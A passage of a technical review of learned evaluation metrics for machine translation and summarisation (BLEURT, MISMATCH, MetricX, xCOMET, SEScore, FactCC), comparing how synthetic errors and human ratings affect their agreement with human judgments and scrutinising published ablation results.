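A more basic problem with the Set Transformer is that it can't learn to give FactCC more weight than BLEU. It is permutation-invariant, meaning that reordering its inputs never changes its output, so f(s₁, s₂) = f(s₂, s₁) for any two scores. Suppose one candidate copies the reference but adds "not", and scores 0.8 on BLEU and 0.1 on FactCC. Another is a faithful paraphrase that scores 0.1 on BLEU and 0.8 on FactCC. People would rate these candidates very differently, but the network returns the same features for both because it receives the same two values. It can still use properties that don't depend on order, such as the average score, the highest score or the spread.

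The standard remedy is to attach a code for the metric to each score, so that the inputs become (BLEU, 0.8) and (FactCC, 0.1). Reordering these pairs still has no effect, but swapping the scores between the two metrics does. *MISMATCH* doesn't mention any such code. Its stated aim is for the features to stay the same under any reordering of the metric scores, which would erase the difference between the two candidates. The README of *mismatch-eval*, IBM's code repository for the paper, contains only the title, so it doesn't show whether metric codes are used either.

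The borrowed scores clearly improve the model's predictions, so either the program tracks which metric each score came from in a way the paper doesn't describe, or an unlabelled set of scores is more informative than the example suggests. It's also unclear why the order of the scores should be irrelevant. Permutation invariance is useful when the number of inputs varies, but MISMATCH has a fixed list of metrics, and an ordinary layer could take their scores in a fixed order.

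### MetricX and its two rounds of ratings

MetricX uses human ratings in both rounds of training and has no separate synthetic stage. Its synthetic examples only add rare failures, such as undertranslation (leaving out part of the source) or unrelated output. One example from Juraska and colleagues pairs a German sentence about training twice as many students with the unrelated candidate translation "She booked a return flight and went home the next day".

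The network takes the source, candidate and reference as one input, with a heading before each, and outputs a single number. The loss is the squared error in both rounds. The two most recent versions that Juraska and colleagues describe compare as follows:

| | MetricX-24 | MetricX-25 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | mT5-XXL, 13 billion parameters | Gemma 3, 12 billion parameters |
| Round one | DA ratings, 16,000 steps of 256 examples | DA ratings, 10,000 steps of 128 examples |
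| Round two | MQM and DA ratings, 4 to 1, for 8,000 steps | MQM and DA ratings in equal parts, for 10,000 steps |
| Learning rate at its peak | 0.001, then 0.0002 | 0.00005, then 0.00001 |
| Input length | Up to 512 tokens per text | Up to 4,096 tokens in total |
| Final scores | 0 to 25, lower is better | 0 upwards, lower is better |

In round one, the program adjusts each DA rating for the rater's habits by subtracting the rater's average and dividing by the rater's standard deviation. A 70 becomes −1 if the rater averages 80 with a standard deviation of 10, but +1 if the rater averages 50 with a standard deviation of 20. The program then reverses the sign, because lower is better in MQM, and limits the result to between −1 and 1.

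Round two consists mainly of MQM ratings, which are better but exist for only a few languages. When Juraska and colleagues used MQM ratings alone, the metric got worse at other languages. On English–Czech, which has no MQM training data, segment-level accuracy fell from 59.5% after round one to 57.4% after round two. When they added some DA ratings to round two, it was 60.2%. They used the original DA scores, converted to the MQM scale so that a DA score of 80 becomes a penalty of 5.

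More human ratings don't always improve a metric. Juraska and colleagues left out the 2021 ratings of translations into English because including them made the metric worse. They trained MetricX-24 without the 2020 MQM ratings for the same reason.

Synthetic examples make up a small share of MetricX-24's training data. For each kind of failure, the mix contains one synthetic example per 100 rated ones in round one and one per 5,000 in round two. With six kinds in use and the step counts in the table, this comes to about 230,000 synthetic examples in round one and about 2,500 out of two million in round two. BLEURT's synthetic stage, in contrast, contains no rated examples. A few thousand examples can be enough for MetricX because the failures are crude and the labels are already on the right scale. But the examples of missing punctuation didn't help. Juraska and colleagues suspect that a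 penalty of only 1 is too lenient because the references used to make these examples are often imperfect.

### The change to Gemma 3

Gemma 3 normally generates text one token at a time. To turn it into a metric, Juraska and colleagues copied its weights into an encoder, averaged the vectors of all the tokens and added an output layer for the score. Gemma 3 can process much longer texts than mT5 and supports over 140 languages, compared with mT5's 101. Some WMT test items are now several paragraphs long, and long texts can have MQM penalties above 25, so MetricX-25 has no upper limit on its scores.

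The input now also names the two languages and, where relevant, the dialect. In one example, the target is British English, the reference has "a draught from a grave" and the candidate has "a draft from a grave". With the dialect in the input, the metric can learn to treat "draft" as an error for British readers but not for American ones. This information should also help when the source and target are two dialects of the same language and much of the text should stay unchanged.

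Another line states whether the score should imitate MQM or ESA. Juraska and colleagues kept the only available ESA ratings for validation, so in training they labelled the DA ratings "ESA". They chose DA because both protocols run from 0 to 100 and their scores have similar distributions. A model trained on both types of rating in one round did about as well on each as a model trained on that type alone.

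Training in two rounds further improved accuracy on individual texts. On Japanese–Chinese, a single round on DA and MQM ratings together gave a segment-level accuracy of 56.2%, and adding a first round on DA ratings raised it to 58.2%. On English–German, the gain was about one point. Both comparisons use one training run per model, so the smaller gain could partly be chance.

MetricX-24 can score a candidate from the source, the reference or both, because its training mixes all three kinds of input. MetricX-25's training includes examples without a source only in the first round. MQM raters saw the source but no reference, so an MQM score may be a misleading label for an input that lacks the source.

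### Scores, error types, spans and explanations

BLEURT and MetricX return only a number, which is enough to rank two systems but doesn't help a developer find the mistakes. Other designs return more than a number. The table gives invented examples of what each design might return for the candidate in which the museum "closed" after two years "of operation".

| Metric | Output |
|---|---|
| BLEURT | −1.1 |
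| MetricX | 11 (a penalty) |
| MISMATCH | Correctness 0.2, thoroughness 0.4, predicate error |
| xCOMET | 0.58, with "closed" and "operation" marked as major errors |
| InstructScore | −10, with the type, place, severity and an explanation for each of the two errors |

MISMATCH predicts only one error type, even if there are several errors, and doesn't show where the error is. In one example from the paper, the reference describes a mounted police officer riding past parked cars, and the candidate caption describes a man riding a horse on a city street. The model predicted the hypernym type, which fits "man" for "police officer" but doesn't cover the missing cars. It rated the caption 0.82 for correctness and 0.74 for thoroughness, while people gave it a perfect 1 for both.

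To mark errors in the text, Guerreiro, Rei and colleagues (2023), in *xCOMET*, put two output layers on one multilingual encoder. One predicts a score for the whole translation. The other labels every token as correct or as part of a minor, major or critical error, and the program joins neighbouring error tokens into spans. The loss is

L = (1 − λ)(y − ŷ)² + λH

where y is the human score, ŷ is the predicted score, H is the cross-entropy of the token labels and λ sets the balance between the two tasks. Most tokens are correct, so a mistake on a critical token counts more than six times as much in H as a mistake on a correct one. The program computes L for inputs with the source, the reference and both, and adds up the results.

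Training has three phases, with a different λ in each:

- About 1 million DA ratings, with no training on token labels (λ = 0).
- 176,000 examples with MQM labels, with λ = 0.983, so that nearly all the weight is on the spans.
- About 25,000 translations that three annotators each marked, with λ = 0.055, to restore the quality of the scores.

The final score also takes the spans into account. The program adds up their MQM penalties, with 10 points for a critical error, and converts the total, e, into a span score of (25 − e)/25, or 0 if e is 25 or more. A translation with two minor errors and one major error has a penalty of 7 and a span score of 0.72. If the score layer gives 0.80 from the source, 0.76 from the reference and 0.78 from both, the final score is 0.80/9 + 0.76/3 + 0.78/3 + 0.72 × 2/9, or about 0.76.

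xCOMET trains on synthetic data only once the MQM examples are introduced. Part of this data is DEMETR, a collection of translations with deliberate errors of meaning, grammar and word form. Guerreiro and colleagues also created three kinds of hallucination, which is output that the source does not support. They replaced a translation with a random sentence, replaced it with a wrong translation that is close to the source in meaning, or repeated a few words up to ten times, as in "What is the situation on the island the island the island". They used a separate program, SMAUG, to change names and numbers and add negations, but only for testing. DEMETR was originally a test collection, but because xCOMET has trained on it, a good result there would no longer show that xCOMET can handle unfamiliar errors.

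The marked error spans are useful but far from reliable. On WMT data from 2022, the larger xCOMET model reached an average F1 of 0.28 for the characters it marked, where 1 would mean full agreement with the annotators on the location and severity of errors. GPT-4, prompted with five examples, reached 0.26. Both scores fall short of 1 partly because annotators often disagree about where an error begins and ends.

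GemSpanEval, which Juraska and colleagues presented together with MetricX-25, writes out each wrong phrase with its severity and category instead of labelling tokens. If the phrase occurs more than once, this does not show which occurrence is wrong, as in a sentence with two instances of "the" where only one is an error. In the English–German data from 2024, 21% of the error spans were ambiguous in this way. For these spans, the model also writes out the neighbouring words.

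*INSTRUCTSCORE* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) trained LLaMA, a language model with 7 billion parameters, to write a report explaining the errors in each candidate, without using any human ratings. GPT-4 produced the training data. Given a sentence and a list of error types and severities, it wrote a candidate with these errors and explained each one. It also paraphrased the original sentence to serve as the reference, so that LLaMA couldn't find the errors just by looking for words that differ. The training loss is −log P(report | reference, candidate), the standard loss for generating text. The score is minus the sum of the MQM penalties for the errors in the report.

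The first version of the model often wrote faulty reports. One report listed "whole family loves reading" as an error in the candidate, which didn't contain that phrase. To reduce such mistakes, Xu and colleagues had the model write several reports on real system output and asked GPT-4 to check the type, location, severity and explanation of every error. A report on four errors has 16 such fields. If one error doesn't exist, all four of its fields are wrong, and if another error has the wrong severity, the report scores 11/16. They then trained the model on the highest-scoring report for each candidate, which raised human ratings of its reports by 13.7%. Because GPT-4 both made the data and judged the reports, this step can't correct errors that GPT-4 fails to recognise.

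## Experiments that remove the synthetic stage or the human ratings

The most direct way to find out what a training stage contributes is an ablation, which means retraining the metric without that stage and comparing the two versions. Ablations of BLEURT, MISMATCH and MetricX have removed the synthetic errors. SEScore and SEScore2 learn only from synthetic errors, though one experiment added human ratings to SEScore2 afterwards.

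### BLEURT with and without synthetic pretraining

Sellam and colleagues tested BLEURT on three years of WMT data, each time training it only on ratings from earlier years. The table shows tau, averaged over seven language pairs with English as the target and multiplied by 100.

| Test year | Rated training examples | Large model, without → with synthetic stage | Small model, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
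| 2017 | 5,360 | 59.8 → 62.5 | 56.8 → 61.0 |
| 2018 | 9,492 | 34.5 → 35.6 | 33.6 → 34.9 |
| 2019 | 147,691 | 33.2 → 33.8 | 32.3 → 33.6 |

The synthetic stage helped every time, but the gains are modest. For the large model, the gain in 2019 was about three more correctly ordered pairs per thousand. The small model, which has half as many layers, gained more, including 7.4 points on Chinese–English in 2017. In all three years, the small model with synthetic pretraining outperformed the large one without it. Most of the benefit came in the first 400,000 steps, half of the synthetic stage.

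Sellam and colleagues attribute the larger gain in 2017 to the small number of ratings available that year. This is plausible but probably not the whole explanation. Between 2017 and 2018 the training set less than doubled, yet the large model's gain fell by more than half. The training set then grew fifteenfold, but the small model's gain stayed at 1.3 points. The human ratings in the later test sets are also noisier, which lowers all correlations and shrinks the differences between metrics. The correlation for sentence-level BLEU, which isn't trained, fell from 32.4 to 22.8 between 2017 and 2018.

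BERTScore uses neither synthetic errors nor ratings, so comparing it with BLEURT gives a rough idea of how much the two stages add together. With the same BERT encoder, BERTScore reached 53.3, 31.0 and 30.0 in the three years, and BLEURT's lead over it shrank from about nine points to about four. With RoBERTa, a stronger encoder, BERTScore reached 32.0 in 2019 and tied with BLEURT on that year's official measure, which ignores pairs of translations that people rated less than 25 points apart.

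### Training on bad translations and testing on good ones

Sellam and colleagues also wanted to know what happens when a metric has to judge translations that are better than any it was trained on. They used the 2017 data because each translation had 15 human scores, which makes the ratings unusually reliable. They sorted the translations into ten bins of equal size, from the worst (bin 1) to the best (bin 10), and sampled from bin B with these probabilities:

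- for training, 1 / B^α
- for testing, 1 / (11 − B)^α

The skew factor α sets how extreme the selection is. At α = 0, the training set includes every translation. At α = 1, it includes all of the worst bin and a tenth of the best. At α = 3, it includes one in a thousand translations from the best bin, and about five out of six training examples come from the worst bin. Sellam and colleagues varied α separately for training and testing.

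Every metric did worse when the test set contained mostly good translations, because these are harder to rank. Skewing the training set had a much bigger effect on BLEURT without synthetic pretraining. This version fell below BERTScore at a skew of α = 1 and below BLEU, which counts shared words, from α = 1.5. With synthetic pretraining, BLEURT stayed ahead of both until α = 3.

A likely reason is that the synthetic variants range from good paraphrases to empty sentences, so the pretrained model has already been trained on examples that resemble good candidates. However, the skewed training sets are also smaller, with about 1,600 examples at α = 1 and only about 640 at α = 3. The experiment had no control with the same number of randomly chosen examples, so some of the damage may come from having too few ratings rather than from the skew. The synthetic stage protects against both problems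 together, and a developer with a few old ratings would also face both.

### Learning a new task from a few hundred ratings

The experiment on WebNLG varies the number of ratings directly. The data consists of 4,677 pairs of a reference and a machine-written description of database facts, with human ratings for meaning, grammar and fluency. Sellam and colleagues trained three versions of BLEURT on shares of this data from zero to about half:

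- The version without a synthetic stage needed about a third of the data to do better than the older metrics on most of the tasks. It still lagged behind on meaning when the test set contained systems that were absent from training.
- The version with a synthetic stage was competitive with 836 examples.
- The version with a synthetic stage and a round of training on translation ratings was about as good as BERTScore without any WebNLG ratings.

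This is the best evidence that synthetic pretraining can replace some human ratings. WebNLG may be a favourable case, though, because its facts come from DBpedia, a database extracted from Wikipedia, and BLEURT's synthetic sentences also come from Wikipedia.

### BLEU and ROUGE as harmful teachers

To test which of the nine signals in BLEURT's synthetic stage are useful, Sellam and colleagues pretrained the model on one type of signal at a time, and then on all types except one. BERTScore, entailment and the back-translation likelihoods each improved the final metric on the 2017 data, and leaving any of them out made it worse. BLEU and ROUGE made the metric worse, and removing them improved it.

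The earlier museum example shows why this could happen. The candidate in which the museum "closed" contradicts its reference, but its ROUGE score is 0.80. A model that learns to predict this score has to rely on shared words, and learned metrics are supposed to reduce that reliance. Sellam and colleagues kept BLEU and ROUGE as training signals anyway because these scores might agree better with human ratings on other tasks. Even with millions of synthetic examples, the synthetic stage can make the metric worse if the labels are poor.

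### MISMATCH on seven tasks

*MISMATCH* replaces these signals with named error types. Its 98% accuracy on held-out synthetic errors didn't carry over to human ratings of real output. The figures below are averages over three training runs and all the qualities people rated in each task.

| Task | Data set | Rated examples | Tau | Spearman's rho |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | SummEval | 1,600 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
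| Image captions | Flickr30k | 2,007 | 0.49 | 0.62 |
| Question generation | AQG | 2,726 | 0.52 | 0.66 |
| Translation | WMT 2017–2019 | 240,287 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Dialogue | PersonaChat | 420 | 0.31 | 0.40 |
| Data descriptions | WebNLG | 5,918 | 0.39 | 0.49 |
| Natural language inference | MNLI | 9,818 | 0.89 | 0.92 |

Excluding the inference task, which doesn't involve quality ratings, the average tau is 0.39. The number of ratings explains little of the variation, since translation has by far the most ratings but its tau is in the lower half. The dialogue result is the least certain because its test set has only 84 examples, a fifth of the 420 available.

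The kind of text seems to matter more. The three rating tasks with the highest tau are questions, captions and data descriptions, the same kinds of text that the synthetic errors came from. The rated questions may also contain errors that resemble the synthetic ones. In one example from the paper, the reference is "Cate Shortland was the director on which movies?" and the candidate is "Cate Shortland director which movies?", which looks like the output of a program that deletes common words. Summaries, dialogue and translations have no counterpart in the synthetic data, and their taus are all 0.35 or lower.

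All seven results could be somewhat optimistic. The paper describes an 80/20 split between training and test data but doesn't mention keeping candidates with the same source together, as Sellam and colleagues did when they set aside validation data for BLEURT. If candidates with the same source appear in both sets, a model can learn during training that the source is difficult, which can improve its test results.

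### How much the error types add

*MISMATCH* compares four versions of its model: BERT's text features alone, those features with the synthetic stage, those features with the scores of existing metrics, and the full model. The results appear only in a chart, but the paper's text describes the pattern.

Without the metric scores, the synthetic stage improved the model's predictions considerably, especially for captions, questions, dialogue and data descriptions. Adding the metric scores also improved the predictions considerably, but the synthetic stage then gave only a small gain. The scores also helped the model learn to recognise the error types from fewer synthetic examples.

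The ablation shows that the 13 error types add little to metrics that already exist. It does not show that synthetic errors are nearly useless, because two of the input metrics, BLEURT and FactCC, were trained on their own synthetic errors. The version without a synthetic stage therefore still benefits from synthetic errors indirectly.

On some tasks, metrics that are quick to compute, such as ROUGE, worked about as well as slow neural metrics when used as inputs, but the difference was noticeable on captions, questions, translation and data descriptions. According to the paper, it isn't clear why the error types help some tasks much more than others.

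### The claim to beat BLEURT

*MISMATCH* reports that its model outperforms BLEURT on all language pairs in the 2018 and 2019 WMT data, and says this shows that error types are better training signals than the scores of older metrics. The table gives tau, multiplied by 100, for BLEURT, then MISMATCH.

| Translation into English from | 2018 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Czech | 35.6 → 36.0 | |
| German | 44.2 → 44.7 | 31.2 → 31.6 |
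| Estonian | 40.0 → 40.6 | |
| Finnish | 32.1 → 33.3 | 31.7 → 32.3 |
| Gujarati | | 28.3 → 28.1 |
| Kazakh | | 39.5 → 40.5 |
| Lithuanian | | 35.2 → 35.4 |
| Russian | 31.9 → 32.5 | 28.3 → 28.3 |
| Turkish | 35.5 → 36.0 | |
| Chinese | 29.7 → 30.4 | 42.7 → 45.8 |
| Average as printed | 35.6 → 36.9 | 33.8 → 33.9 |
| Average recomputed from the rows | 35.6 → 36.2 | 33.8 → 34.6 |

The first part of the claim is wrong for 2019, when MISMATCH was slightly worse on Gujarati and tied on Russian. Both of its printed averages are also wrong. The correct gain is about 0.6 points in 2018, half the gain calculated from the printed average, and about 0.7 in 2019, not the printed 0.1. Chinese accounts for three fifths of the 2019 gain, and the average gain on the other six language pairs is only 0.3 points.

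The second part of the claim doesn't follow from these numbers, even where MISMATCH is ahead. MISMATCH takes BLEURT's score as one of its inputs, so a gain of less than one point is small and might not come from the error types.

The two models may also have been trained on different ratings. The BLEURT figures are identical to those that Sellam and colleagues reported, and they trained BLEURT only on ratings from before each test year. MISMATCH was fine-tuned on ratings from 2017 to 2019, and the paper doesn't state whether the test years were left out for this comparison or which version of BLEURT supplied MISMATCH's input scores. Xu and colleagues note that BLEURT's training data includes WMT ratings from 2015 to 2019. If MISMATCH used a version trained on all of these, one of its inputs came from a model trained on the same ratings that were used to test MISMATCH.

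A fair test would keep BLEURT and its synthetic data unchanged and vary only the labels, using nine signals in one version and the 13 error types in the other.

### The high score on natural language inference

The highest tau in the *MISMATCH* results, 0.89, is on MNLI, a data set for natural language inference. In this task, a model classifies pairs of sentences, as the entailment models behind BLEURT's and SEScore's labels do. MNLI labels each pair as entailment, contradiction or neither, which *MISMATCH* converts to 1, −1 or 0. Unlike the other tasks, this one has no human ratings of a candidate's quality.

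Most of the performance also seems to come from existing models. With text features alone, tau was 0.0. This is surprisingly poor, because BERT can learn the task well enough that Sellam and colleagues used a BERT model trained on MNLI to produce BLEURT's entailment labels. Tau was high only after the metric scores were added, and the choice between low-compute and high-compute metrics mattered more here than on any other task. The high-compute group includes ANLI, which is an inference model, and SummaC, which uses inference models to check summaries.

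The paper doesn't specify the ANLI model's training data, but models of this type commonly train on MNLI along with other data sets. The 9,818 examples are about as many as in each MNLI validation set, which models normally don't train on, so the ANLI model may have trained on MNLI without seeing these exact pairs. Information from MNLI could also have reached MISMATCH through BLEURT, whose original version learned to imitate a model trained on MNLI. The 0.89 therefore mostly shows that MISMATCH can reproduce an inference model's answer, and any average of the results should exclude it.

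### Metrics that learn without human ratings

SEScore and SEScore2 skip the second stage. Xu and colleagues compared SEScore with BLEURT and with COMET, a widely used translation metric trained on DA ratings, on translations with MQM scores. They also tested two reduced versions of SEScore. One counts every synthetic error as minor, and the other uses no synthetic errors and measures only the similarity of the two sentences' averaged word vectors. The table shows segment-level tau.

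| Metric | English–German 2020 | English–German 2021 | Chinese–English 2020 | Chinese–English 2021 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vector similarity, no synthetic errors | 0.129 | 0.004 | 0.180 | 0.044 | 0.089 |
| SEScore, all errors minor | 0.249 | 0.103 | 0.234 | 0.097 | 0.171 |
| SEScore | 0.273 | 0.139 | 0.261 | 0.108 | 0.195 |
| BLEURT | 0.229 | 0.052 | 0.218 | 0.078 | 0.144 |
| COMET | 0.283 | 0.103 | 0.256 | 0.114 | 0.189 |

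SEScore did about as well as COMET and clearly better than BLEURT, without training on any human ratings. About three quarters of its advantage over plain vector similarity remains when all errors count as minor, so the number of errors in a sentence is a useful label even without severity. Severity mattered more for ranking whole systems. Besides the extreme 2020 Chinese–English result described earlier, severity labels also raised the system-level correlation from 0.549 to 0.706 on English–German in 2020, and from 0.278 to 0.501 on Chinese–English in 2021.

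Vector similarity is a weak baseline, so comparing against it somewhat exaggerates the benefit of synthetic errors. BERTScore, which also needs no ratings but compares individual tokens, averages 0.137 on the same four test sets.

Another ablation trained the metric on one kind of edit at a time, and each kind raised tau by at least 0.05 over vector similarity. On Chinese–English, a metric trained only on swapped words came within about 0.01 of one trained on all four kinds, although swapping two words is the crudest of the edits. On English–German, swaps helped only moderately. Xu and colleagues conclude that the best mix depends on which errors the systems make.

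SEScore also has some advantage in the comparison with COMET, because the test ratings are MQM scores and SEScore's labels copy the MQM weights, while COMET was trained on DA ratings. SEScore also relied indirectly on human judgments. Xu and colleagues chose the version of the metric with the highest tau on human-rated translations of TED talks, and the entailment models behind the severity labels were trained on human-labelled examples.

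### When the synthetic errors come from the wrong kind of text

A metric trained without human ratings depends entirely on its synthetic data, so the choice of sentences to damage can determine how well it works. Xu and colleagues tested this by applying a version of SEScore trained on damaged news sentences to two other tasks. On WebNLG, it reached a tau of 0.396, almost the same as the 0.399 of a version trained on damaged WebNLG sentences.

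On image captions, the news version had a system-level correlation with human ratings of −0.04, compared with 0.78 for a version trained on damaged captions. There were only 11 captioning systems, so neither number is precise, but the difference is large. Adding errors to 40,000 captions takes much less work than collecting 40,000 ratings, and in this case it was enough to produce a metric that correlated well with human ratings.

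### Adding human ratings to SEScore2

SEScore2, with its more realistic errors, improved on SEScore in all six of the comparisons that Xu and colleagues made. Its tau was as follows:

| Task | SEScore | SEScore2 | BLEURT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese–English translation | 0.281 | 0.310 | 0.291 |
| German–English translation | 0.249 | 0.250 | 0.266 |
| English–German translation | 0.226 | 0.243 | 0.252 |
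| English–Japanese speech translation | 0.361 | 0.458 | 0.463 |
| Data descriptions | 0.155 | 0.182 | 0.168 |
| Dialogue | 0.205 | 0.233 | 0.229 |
| Average | 0.246 | 0.279 | 0.278 |

On average, SEScore2 performs as well as BLEURT, which was trained on both synthetic data and several years of human ratings. Performance rose steeply over the first million synthetic examples and had nearly levelled off by the fourth million.

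The severity labels mattered most for deletions. When the training data contained only deletions, severity labels raised tau by 52% on news and 81% on talks. For insertions and replacements, the gains were 5% and 12%. A deleted word can be "the" or the main verb, so the number of deletions alone is a poor measure of severity.

Xu and colleagues then fine-tuned SEScore2, which normally uses no human ratings, on 350,000 English and 59,000 German ratings from WMT, all for news. On news translations from 2021, tau rose from 0.287 to 0.312, which put it ahead of BLEURT and COMET. On translations of TED talks, which are less formal, tau fell from 0.265 to 0.229. The average across the two fell slightly, from 0.276 to 0.271.

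Fine-tuning on human ratings improved the metric on texts similar to the rated ones and made it worse on others. Only one fine-tuning recipe was tested, and one that changed the model less might have done less harm. The metric was also fine-tuned on DA scores but tested against MQM scores, which may have contributed, although the news test had the same mismatch and the ratings helped there. A developer whose ratings come from one domain and whose users work in another can't assume that fine-tuning on those ratings will improve the metric.

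### A few synthetic examples in MetricX

MetricX has plenty of human ratings, and its developers add synthetic examples for a narrower purpose. *MetricX-23* (Juraska, Finkelstein and colleagues, 2023) reports that a version trained on DA ratings failed a basic check. It should have scored an exact copy of the reference at least as high as a machine translation, but it did so only 31% of the time. Real systems rarely reproduce the reference word for word, so the metric had hardly any opportunity to learn that an exact match is perfect.

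They fixed this with synthetic examples, using copies of the reference labelled with the best possible score and empty translations labelled with the worst. The table shows the effect of adding these to the first round of training (on DA ratings), the second (on MQM ratings) or both. The figures are percentages, averaged over three training runs.

| Synthetic examples in | Segment-level accuracy, English–German | Segment-level accuracy, Chinese–English | Exact copies ranked correctly |
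|---|---|---|---|
| Neither round | 61.50 | 54.09 | 46.20 |
| First round | 61.46 | 53.70 | 82.03 |
| Second round | 61.61 | 54.05 | 91.93 |
| Both rounds | 61.35 | 53.61 | 97.53 |

About 2,000 examples of each kind in the second round were enough to double the success rate on exact copies. Agreement with human ratings of individual translations hardly changed, and the differences are about as large as those between repeated runs of the same recipe. At the system level, the second-round examples raised accuracy on English–German from 73.9% to 75.2% and lowered it on Chinese–English from 86.5% to 85.7%. The large gain is on the weakness that the examples target, so we can't infer from it whether they help with other errors.

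Juraska and colleagues repeated the comparison for MetricX-24, with more kinds of synthetic failure, and found the same pattern. The synthetic examples made the metric much better at recognising inserted errors, while agreement with MQM ratings changed only slightly, rising in some cases and falling in others. They trained each version only once, so the small changes could be due to chance.

These results differ from BLEURT's mainly because MetricX-23 had far more ratings: about a million DA ratings and 114,000 MQM ratings, whereas BLEURT's largest gain came with 5,360. A training set that large already contains the ordinary errors, so synthetic examples can only add rare ones. Those rare errors hardly occur in WMT's test sets either, so correlation with WMT ratings captures little of the benefit.

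### Removing one kind of human rating

MetricX-25 still includes a small share of synthetic examples, but its published ablation removes human ratings instead. The recipe that Juraska and colleagues chose, which uses both DA and MQM ratings, reached a segment-level accuracy of 55.7% on English–German, 69.3% on English–Spanish and 58.2% on Japanese–Chinese. Without any MQM ratings, accuracy fell to 50.4%, 68.5% and 54.5%. Removing the DA ratings instead had a smaller effect, lowering accuracy by at most two points. On English–German, removing the MQM ratings lowered accuracy by about five points, while the synthetic examples in MetricX-23 changed the same measure by less than 0.2.

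The experts' ratings weren't better for every purpose. In ranking whole systems on English–Spanish, the version trained only on DA ratings reached a soft pairwise accuracy of 82.1%, compared with 77.9% for the full recipe. MetricX-23 showed a similar trade-off on English–German. Its system-level accuracy was 82.1% after training on DA ratings and synthetic examples. A second round with MQM ratings improved its scores for individual translations but lowered system-level accuracy to 73.9%.

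## Agreement with human ratings of summaries

Ratings of summaries assess factual consistency with the source and overall quality, which also includes whether the summary covers the main points and reads well. *Towards a Unified Multi-Dimensional Evaluator for Text Generation* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a short summary about the footballer Harry Kane. On a scale from 0 to 1, experts rated it 1.00 for fluency, 0.25 for consistency and 0.00 for coherence. Its single-word ROUGE score was 0.44, which does not show these differences.

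Most of the metrics trained on synthetic errors in summaries check only consistency. They take a document and a summary, or a single summary sentence, and output the probability that the document supports it.

### The rated summaries

The standard collection of quality ratings is *SummEval* (Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues, 2020), which covers the output of 16 systems on 100 articles from CNN/DailyMail, a set of news articles with bullet-point summaries written by people. *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (2023) gives the number of systems as 17 and reports that three experts rated each summary from 1 to 5 for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. Crowd workers also rated the summaries, but their scores distinguish less clearly between good and bad ones. The experts' average fluency score was 1.7 for a summary containing the words "camera camera camera" and 5.0 for a flawless one,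 while the crowd workers' averages were 2.8 and 3.4.

A high correlation on SummEval doesn't prove that a metric can detect false statements. At the system level, the average length of passages copied from the article had a tau of 0.65 with the experts' consistency ratings. Only two tested metrics, ROUGE-3 and one version of BERTScore, did better. Systems that copy whole passages rarely get the facts wrong, so a program that only measures copying can rank them well. These figures are also imprecise because they are based on only 16 systems.

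Some of the references are also poor. One ends with an invitation to click for the latest Manchester United news, and the experts gave it 2.0 for consistency. This is a problem for training because several of the methods below treat references as correct.

Benchmarks that cover only consistency pool labels from several data sets. The summary part of the TRUE benchmark has five sets, based on articles from CNN/DailyMail and from XSum, a collection of BBC articles in which the opening sentence serves as the summary. The usual measure on TRUE is ROC-AUC, the probability that a checker gives a random consistent summary a higher score than a random inconsistent one. LLM-AggreFact combines ten data sets, four with summaries and the rest mostly with answers to questions. It uses balanced accuracy, the average of the share of supported claims that the checker accepts and the share of unsupported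 claims that it rejects. If 90 of 100 claims are supported, a checker that accepts everything is right 90% of the time, but its balanced accuracy is 50%.

### Swaps and negations

FactCC, one of MISMATCH's inputs, is the best-known checker trained on errors made by rules. Kryściński, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, built its training data from CNN/DailyMail articles, without using any summaries:

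- The program picks a random sentence from an article. The article obviously supports it, so the label is "consistent".
- Back-translation through one of five languages gives a paraphrase, which is also labelled consistent.
- Four rules produce inconsistent versions. They replace a name with another name from the article, do the same with a number or date, change a pronoun, or add or remove a "not".
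- To imitate the clumsiness of real summaries, the program randomly repeats or deletes words without changing the label.

This gave 1,003,355 examples, about half of them inconsistent. BERT learned to classify them from the article and the sentence together. On 503 sentences from real summaries, which the researchers labelled, FactCC had a balanced accuracy of 74.2%. The same BERT model reached only 51.5% after training on the inference data set MNLI and 52.1% after training on a fact-checking data set.

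In a second test, FactCC had to choose between a correct and an incorrect sentence. It chose wrongly 30.0% of the time, slightly less often than an older inference model (32.4%).

A variant, FactCCX, also marks the suspicious words and the relevant passage in the article. With these highlights, crowd workers checked sentences 21% faster and agreed with each other more often, though some of the extra agreement may be because they followed the same highlights.

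### How real errors differ

Kryściński and colleagues chose their rules after studying real summaries, where most of the errors they found were wrong names, numbers and pronouns. In *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization*, Goyal and Durrett (2021) tested whether the errors these rules produce resemble those of real systems. They sorted errors into intrinsic ones, which garble information from the source, and extrinsic ones, which add new information.

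On XSum, 60% of the errors made by BART, then a leading summarisation model, were extrinsic. On CNN/DailyMail, only 14% of the summaries contained any error. Most of these errors were intrinsic and concerned events, typically because the system had shortened or merged sentences. In one summary, two boys were in critical condition "at the U.S. Virgin Islands", when they were actually in hospital after a trip there.

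FactCC's rules produce few errors that add outside information, because the names and numbers they swap in come from the same article. They also produce few event errors, and almost all of those come from swapped pronouns.

Goyal and Durrett then trained three types of checker on different data. The table shows the range of balanced accuracy across the three types, in percent. "Unlikely paraphrases" are the tenth-best suggestions of a paraphrasing model, whose errors should be more natural than those the rules produce.

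| Training data | Held-out synthetic errors | Real summaries, CNN/DailyMail | Real summaries, XSum |
|---|---|---|---|
| FactCC's rules | 94–96 | 72–77 | 51–54 |
| Unlikely paraphrases | 91–98 | 64–72 | 52–54 |
| 2,000 XSum summaries labelled by people | | 56 (best checker) | 66–79 |

The checkers recognised synthetic errors almost perfectly, but on XSum they were barely better than guessing. *MISMATCH* has a similar gap between synthetic errors and real summaries. The natural-looking paraphrases did no better than the rules, so an error that reads well isn't necessarily one that a summarisation system would make.

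On XSum, training on 2,000 human labels worked better than training on 40,000 to 50,000 synthetic examples, especially when the labels marked which words were wrong. But the human labels didn't transfer to other data either. The best checker trained on XSum labels fell to 56% on CNN/DailyMail, far below the checkers trained with rules. The two data sets contain different errors, so human labels are better training data only if they come from the kind of summary the checker will be used on.

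### More plausible false summaries

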